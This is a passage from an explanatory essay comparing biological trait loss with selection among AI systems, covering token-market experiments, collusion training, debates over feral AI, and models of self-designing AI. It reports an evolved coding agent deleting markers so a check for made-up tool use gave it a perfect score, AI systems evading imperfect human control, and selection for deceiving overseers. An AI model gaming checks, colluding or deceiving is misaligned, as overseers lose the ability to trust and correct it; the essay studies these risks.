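| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection in the token market was severe from the start. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that wrote 160 tokens still lost 60 units a round, so agents were still under pressure to write less when the experiment ended. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final token market descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection.

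The written working disappeared because it was costly. Accuracy fell as a side effect, because the model needs the working to get long sums right and the market did not penalise wrong answers. Written working and accuracy were closely correlated in all three populations, including the one without selection. Rewriting alone seemed to make agents' answers longer and more accurate, though the trend was not statistically significant with ten runs. If the trend was real, selection in the token market had to overcome it.

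The surviving prompts show the same contrast. Some in the token market included the instruction "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation", while some in the accuracy market included instructions for step-by-step work. So readable working survived when selection rewarded only correct answers. But the selection acted on prompts written in English, and the model's weights never changed. Training that changes the weights could favour working that helps the model but people can't follow.

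The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have learned to economise. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test whether accuracy would return if the final token-market population were moved into the accuracy market. But the underlying model had lost nothing, so giving it the original prompt should restore its original performance.

### Tools, collusion and rules of conduct

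Agents can also drop a useful habit by learning from their own results, without any copying or bankruptcy. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained versions of a small Qwen model to use a coding tool for maths. Using the tool cost 0.7 units, compared with 0.2 for answering directly. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents worked through up to five easy problems, with a record of their results in the prompt, and then tried hard ones:

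| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Hard problems solved at the start | Hard problems solved after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no extra training | 45% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen, trained on preferred and rejected answers | 59% | 29% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen, trained by reinforcement learning | 57% | 17% | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 47% | 33% | 26% |

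By these figures, avoiding the tool saved the model trained by reinforcement learning about 0.2 units per hard problem but lost it about 0.7 in rewards. The model had carried over a habit that made sense only on easy problems. Its weights did not change during the rounds, so clearing the record from the prompt should bring the tool use back.

Han and colleagues also trained agents not to collude, then had groups of eight play a game in which collusion was rewarded if enough of them colluded. When success required only four colluders, reinforcement learning cut collusion in the first round from 77% to 36%. But the agents could see one another's results, and collusion increased over the next two rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures made the other agents less likely to collude, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

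Brennan and colleagues measured how long a rule of conduct lasts after it stops being rewarded. They trained small neural networks, not language models, to choose between completing a task and following a rule. Each network encountered each of 144 situations about 139 times, and in 60 of those situations only following the rule earned a reward. The researchers then rewarded only the task, so following the rule meant forgoing the reward.

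Networks that predicted which choice would earn a reward, and trained only on their latest experience, soon abandoned the rule. After three or four further encounters with each situation, they broke it more than 97% of the time. Similar networks that replayed their whole history broke it only 12% of the time after 21 encounters. That is close to what simple counting predicts, since the task had by then earned the reward in

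21 / (139 + 21) ≈ 13%

of all the encounters in the record. Networks of another kind, which learned to repeat whatever had earned them a reward, never broke the rule if they replayed their history.

Replay also preserved bad habits. Brennan and colleagues reversed the order, first rewarding only the task for about 14 encounters per situation. The prediction networks with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 139 encounters in which following it was rewarded. Without replay, the networks fell below that rate within about 30 training rounds, before they had encountered most of the situations even once.

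## Where the comparison between organisms and AI holds and where it fails

In the experiments just described, researchers set every reward and decided which versions to keep, but nobody did this for the cavefish or *Buchnera*. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems evolve more like wild animals or more like farm animals, and the relevance of the cavefish and *Buchnera* to AI depends partly on the answer.

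### Whether AI systems undergo natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet all three. There are many different systems, developers carry features over from one to the next, and some spread more widely than others.

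Hendrycks expects companies and armies that hand more decisions to capable AI agents to beat those that hold back, and he expects the most effective agents to tend to be deceptive and have few moral constraints. Competition would spread these agents even if nobody wanted a ruthless AI, as long as buyers preferred the agents that get results. Evolution sometimes produces altruism, mainly among relatives or between partners who can repay each other, but Hendrycks doubts that either condition will hold between people and much more capable machines.

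Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. A breeder who lets only gentle dogs reproduce meets all three conditions and gets gentle dogs. The key difference is who controls reproduction. People control it in *domesticated selection*, and it has escaped their control in *feral selection*. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI is under natural selection, then draws conclusions that hold only for feral selection. They add that domesticated selection is not necessarily safe, because people also breed fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

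They also argue that fierce competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because crashes drive away passengers and bring penalties from regulators. AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has more uses and engineers understand less about how it works. But breeders produced docile animals without knowing about genes, though they also had accidents, such as poisonous potatoes.

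This dispute is mainly about whether AI will become selfish. Human control is less reassuring when the concern is the loss of traits. Spiegelman controlled every transfer, and his RNA still lost 83% of its length. Animals' defences against predators reached their lowest level after only about 30 generations of domestication. People who control reproduction can remove a trait on purpose, or lose it because they are selecting for something else. A trait is safe only if they value it and can tell whether it is still there.

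### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, draw almost the same distinction. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, as it did when parasites appeared in Tierra. They fear AI development is drifting from the first towards the second.

Farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or wool, which don't affect the farmers' ability to control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people stay in control because of their advantage in that ability. Imperfect control also selects for AI systems that evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, three researchers therefore want the reproduction of AI systems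 to remain under complete, centralised human control.

They also point out that others can select among versions of a model after the developer does. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Even if the developer selected for docility, a platform may later favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), argues that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different aims produced the dog breeds and medieval crops, and such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards one selfish type. Boudry adds that chess programs now far outplay every human without having become harder to control. This example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, and its skill gives it no influence over who copies it, whereas an agent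 that writes software may have such influence.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that decide which agents have descendants. But choosing the tests did not give them full control over what evolved. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that one descendant deleted the markers that a check for made-up tool use relied on. This gave it a perfect score on the check but removed a feature that people wanted.

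Boudry published a shorter version of the essay as a commentary in July 2026, saying that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the danger is. Their response, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), begins with the precautionary principle, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show how close a feral AI is. Both sides agree that a feral AI would be dangerous, and Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

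In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply. Regulators would need measurable thresholds to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls.

### The two processes compared

The differences between organisms and AI systems do not all affect the loss of traits in the same way:

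| Feature | Wild organisms | AI systems | Effect on loss in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets fitness | Surroundings, including other species | Developers, buyers and regulators | Faster or slower, depending on what they reward |
| Variation | Random mutation, often harmful | Design, plus side effects of training | Faster when someone wants the trait gone |
| Copying | Small errors in every generation | Practically exact | Slower for traits that cost nothing |
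| Inheritance | Mostly from parents, though bacteria also swap genes | From any system whose design is available | Easier to reverse |
| Removing one part | Often harms other traits | Clean for tools and instructions, messy for skills stored in weights | Faster for tools, uncertain for skills |
| Cost | Energy, materials and risk | Money, computing time and lost customers | Faster where buyers notice the cost |
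| Generation time | Minutes to decades | Seconds to months | Faster |
| Old versions | Nearly always gone | Often archived | Easier to reverse |

Exact copying nearly eliminates the slow decay of traits that selection no longer maintains. A computer can check a stored program against the original and copy it again if they differ, so a feature can last indefinitely if nothing selects against it. Training can still damage skills that nobody is testing. For example, fine-tuning on harmless examples has weakened models' refusals of harmful requests.

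Designers can also remove a feature far faster than selection can. A broken gene that raises fitness by 1% can take thousands of generations to spread, while a company can delete a tool from its AI system for every user overnight. Deleting a single skill from a model's weights is harder, because skills share weights, much as traits share genes.

An AI model needs about as much memory with an unused skill as without it, so a developer may have little to gain by removing the skill. Developers are much more likely to remove a behaviour that uses computing time or puts off customers.

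Small disadvantages may also matter less when there are few competitors, as in small populations of organisms. If ten large models shared a market and luck strongly affected their success, a feature that put a model at a 1% disadvantage could easily survive. But developers inside a company can compare thousands of versions, so selection there can act on much smaller differences.

Lost features are easier to recover in AI than in most organisms. *Buchnera* cannot take up foreign genes, but developers can borrow a design from a rival. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system could also work out what function it lacks and find code that provides it. Archives also make recovery easier, and Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if the goals of advanced AI systems drift, it may be possible to reset the systems to an earlier state.

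Archiving an old version of an AI system preserves it but doesn't make it competitive. Once restored, it lacks later improvements and faces the same pressures that removed the trait. Someone also has to notice the loss, want the trait back, and still have the power to restore it.

### When AI systems design their successors

Human designers may not remain the main source of variation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which AI systems design their own descendants while people decide how much computing power each lineage gets, and this allocation is the system's fitness. Biological models usually allow mutations to be reversed, so a lineage can return to an earlier state. Harris instead uses a branching tree of programs in which no lineage returns to an earlier point.

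Fitness need not rise in this model, because a program might design a worse successor, which might design a worse one still. A lineage's long-run success depends on the product of its average fitness in each generation. Suppose one program doubles its numbers in the first generation, but its descendants then grow by only 10% per generation. Another doesn't grow at first, but its descendants then grow by 20% per generation. The second lineage overtakes the first within nine generations. A trait that reduces fitness now can therefore survive if it helps a system design better successors.

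Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only exact copies of itself. Under these conditions, average fitness approaches the highest level that any reachable program could have.

Suppose people allocate computing power to AI systems by judgement, and the systems can deceive them. If fitness is the sum of a part due to real capability and a part due to deception, and the two vary independently, evolution maximises both. Harris suggests that judging systems by objective tasks would reduce selection for deceiving people, though systems could still exploit flaws in the tasks.

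Harris's proof also applies to the loss of costly traits, though Harris doesn't discuss it. Let fitness be capability minus a penalty for carrying some trait. The highest reachable fitness then combines the greatest capability with the lowest reachable penalty, so if some program can design a version without the trait, such versions take over. The proof fails if removing the trait also reduces capability, because capability and the penalty then no longer vary independently. The model also leaves out communication between systems and the merging of their code, which could bring back a lost trait.

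Lo and Zhao estimate how much directed change could speed up adaptation. In their simulation, individuals choose between two actions, and the best frequency for choosing one of them shifts from 40% to 60%. At first, only one individual in 10,000 has the new best behaviour. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss in growth caused by the shift. This falls to 22 generations if individuals also learn and pass on what they learn, and to about six if they also generate and test one new variant per generation.

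These figures apply when learning and testing always lead towards the best behaviour. When Lo and Zhao gave the agents a wrong target, more searching only led them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can correct the error if some lineage has kept the right behaviour, but it may be slow. If the agents settle at 62% when 60% is best, the correct lineage grows only about 0.08% faster per generation. It would need about 11,000 generations to rise from one in 10,000 to half the population.

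If a test doesn't measure a trait's benefits, it is the wrong target, and a better search method would remove the useful trait sooner.

### Keeping what does not pay

People can also preserve a feature that brings them no advantage. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and their economies could be more competitive with looser rules. Political constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

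Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. Many people today live far above subsistence, so they can tolerate some inefficiency, but that surplus could disappear if growth stops and populations keep rising. Technology also changes too quickly now for selection to spread the practices best suited to any one stage, but selection would have time to do so if progress slowed.

The rise of farming is Assadi's example of a change that hardly anyone would have chosen. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people per area of land, so farmers tended to win conflicts over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

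Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future in this way: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or weapons and terrain that strongly favour defenders. If each had a 50% chance of arising when the others had not, the chance that none would arise is 0.5³, about 13%. These odds are only illustrative, and Assadi doesn't endorse any particular estimate.

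### Can goodness compete?

Even if developers can give AI systems whatever goals they like, good goals may be a handicap. In a 2025 talk on this problem, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes workers from the values their work serves. A guard hired to protect children, for example, serves the parents' values. Similarly, AI systems could work effectively for human values even if human labour became uncompetitive.

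Bostrom feared that minds with hobbies and inner lives would lose to minds without them. The usual reply is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If one agent wants happy people and its rival wants only paperclips, the first can copy everything the rival does to gain resources and differ only in how it finally uses them. Its values don't put it at a disadvantage, because it delays acting on them until it can do so without falling behind.

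*Bacillus* keeps its spore genes mostly switched off while food is plentiful, but genes that go unused for long enough decay. An agent that keeps redesigning itself or its successors could likewise lose values it never acts on. Exact copying would prevent this loss, but also any improvement.

Carlsmith raises a related problem. An agent that wants its successors to share its values has to use resources to make sure they do, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors value doesn't. If this lets the rival grow 1% faster per generation, and the two start at the same size, the rival will be 145 times as large after 500 generations.

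An agent also can't postpone acting on some values until it has won the competition. One that refuses to lie or steal has to refuse even when lying might help it win. If the most effective strategy causes suffering, an agent that cares about suffering can't copy it without doing the harm it wants to prevent. An agent that protects fragile humans has a weakness its rivals lack, and one that stops to reflect may lose to one that doesn't.

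Carlsmith worries most about "locust-like" values, which favour growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose that burning up a galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% sooner. A locust would do it, but even the paperclip maker would refuse, because it wants the material for paperclips. Agents in an arms race that every side wants to end might persuade each other to stop, but they couldn't persuade a locust, because it loses nothing it values through waste.

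How much this matters depends on whether fast growers can take what others already hold. If defence is easier than attack, slower agents keep their resources even as their share of the total shrinks. A reader of the talk put the chance that defence is easier in space at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy roughly a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is less confident and thinks the best futures would require preventing or restraining at least locust-like agents, but also fears that the necessary control could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

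Competition might also leave more of value than the word "locust" suggests. Locust-like agents would still have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems. Which agent wins would also depend on the environment, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Many kinds of agent might therefore coexist, as species do now.

### What the argument must show about a trait

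To predict that competition will remove a particular trait, one has to show that a mind can lose it without losing something useful, that keeping it is costly, and that nobody who affects the mind's success rewards it. The answers differ from trait to trait:

| Trait | Separable from useful abilities? | Costly? | Unrewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written working | Not for long sums, where accuracy fell without it | Yes, if each word costs money | Only if wrong answers go unpunished |
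| Refusing harmful requests | Largely | Little computing time, but perhaps some customers | Not where customers or courts punish harm |
| Play and leisure | Unknown, since play may help a mind learn | Yes, in time | Unless they help with learning or signalling |
| Consciousness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A trait that meets all three conditions can still last if its cost is too small to affect which systems succeed, or if someone is able and willing to protect it at a loss. A trait that doesn't meet a condition now may meet it later. For example, writing out intermediate steps would become separable if a new kind of model could do long calculations without them, and refusals would become unrewarded if courts stopped punishing harm.

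Bostrom's fear about consciousness depends most on whether consciousness can be separated from the abilities that agents need to compete. Carlsmith thinks it might come with any intelligent agent that can model itself and the world. If so, competition couldn't remove it without also removing some of those abilities. But consciousness might instead be unnecessary for them, in which case its survival would depend on the resources it uses and whether anyone rewards it. Breeders can select for gentle dogs because they can see which dogs bite, but a developer who wanted to preserve consciousness would have no reliable test of whether an AI system has it.
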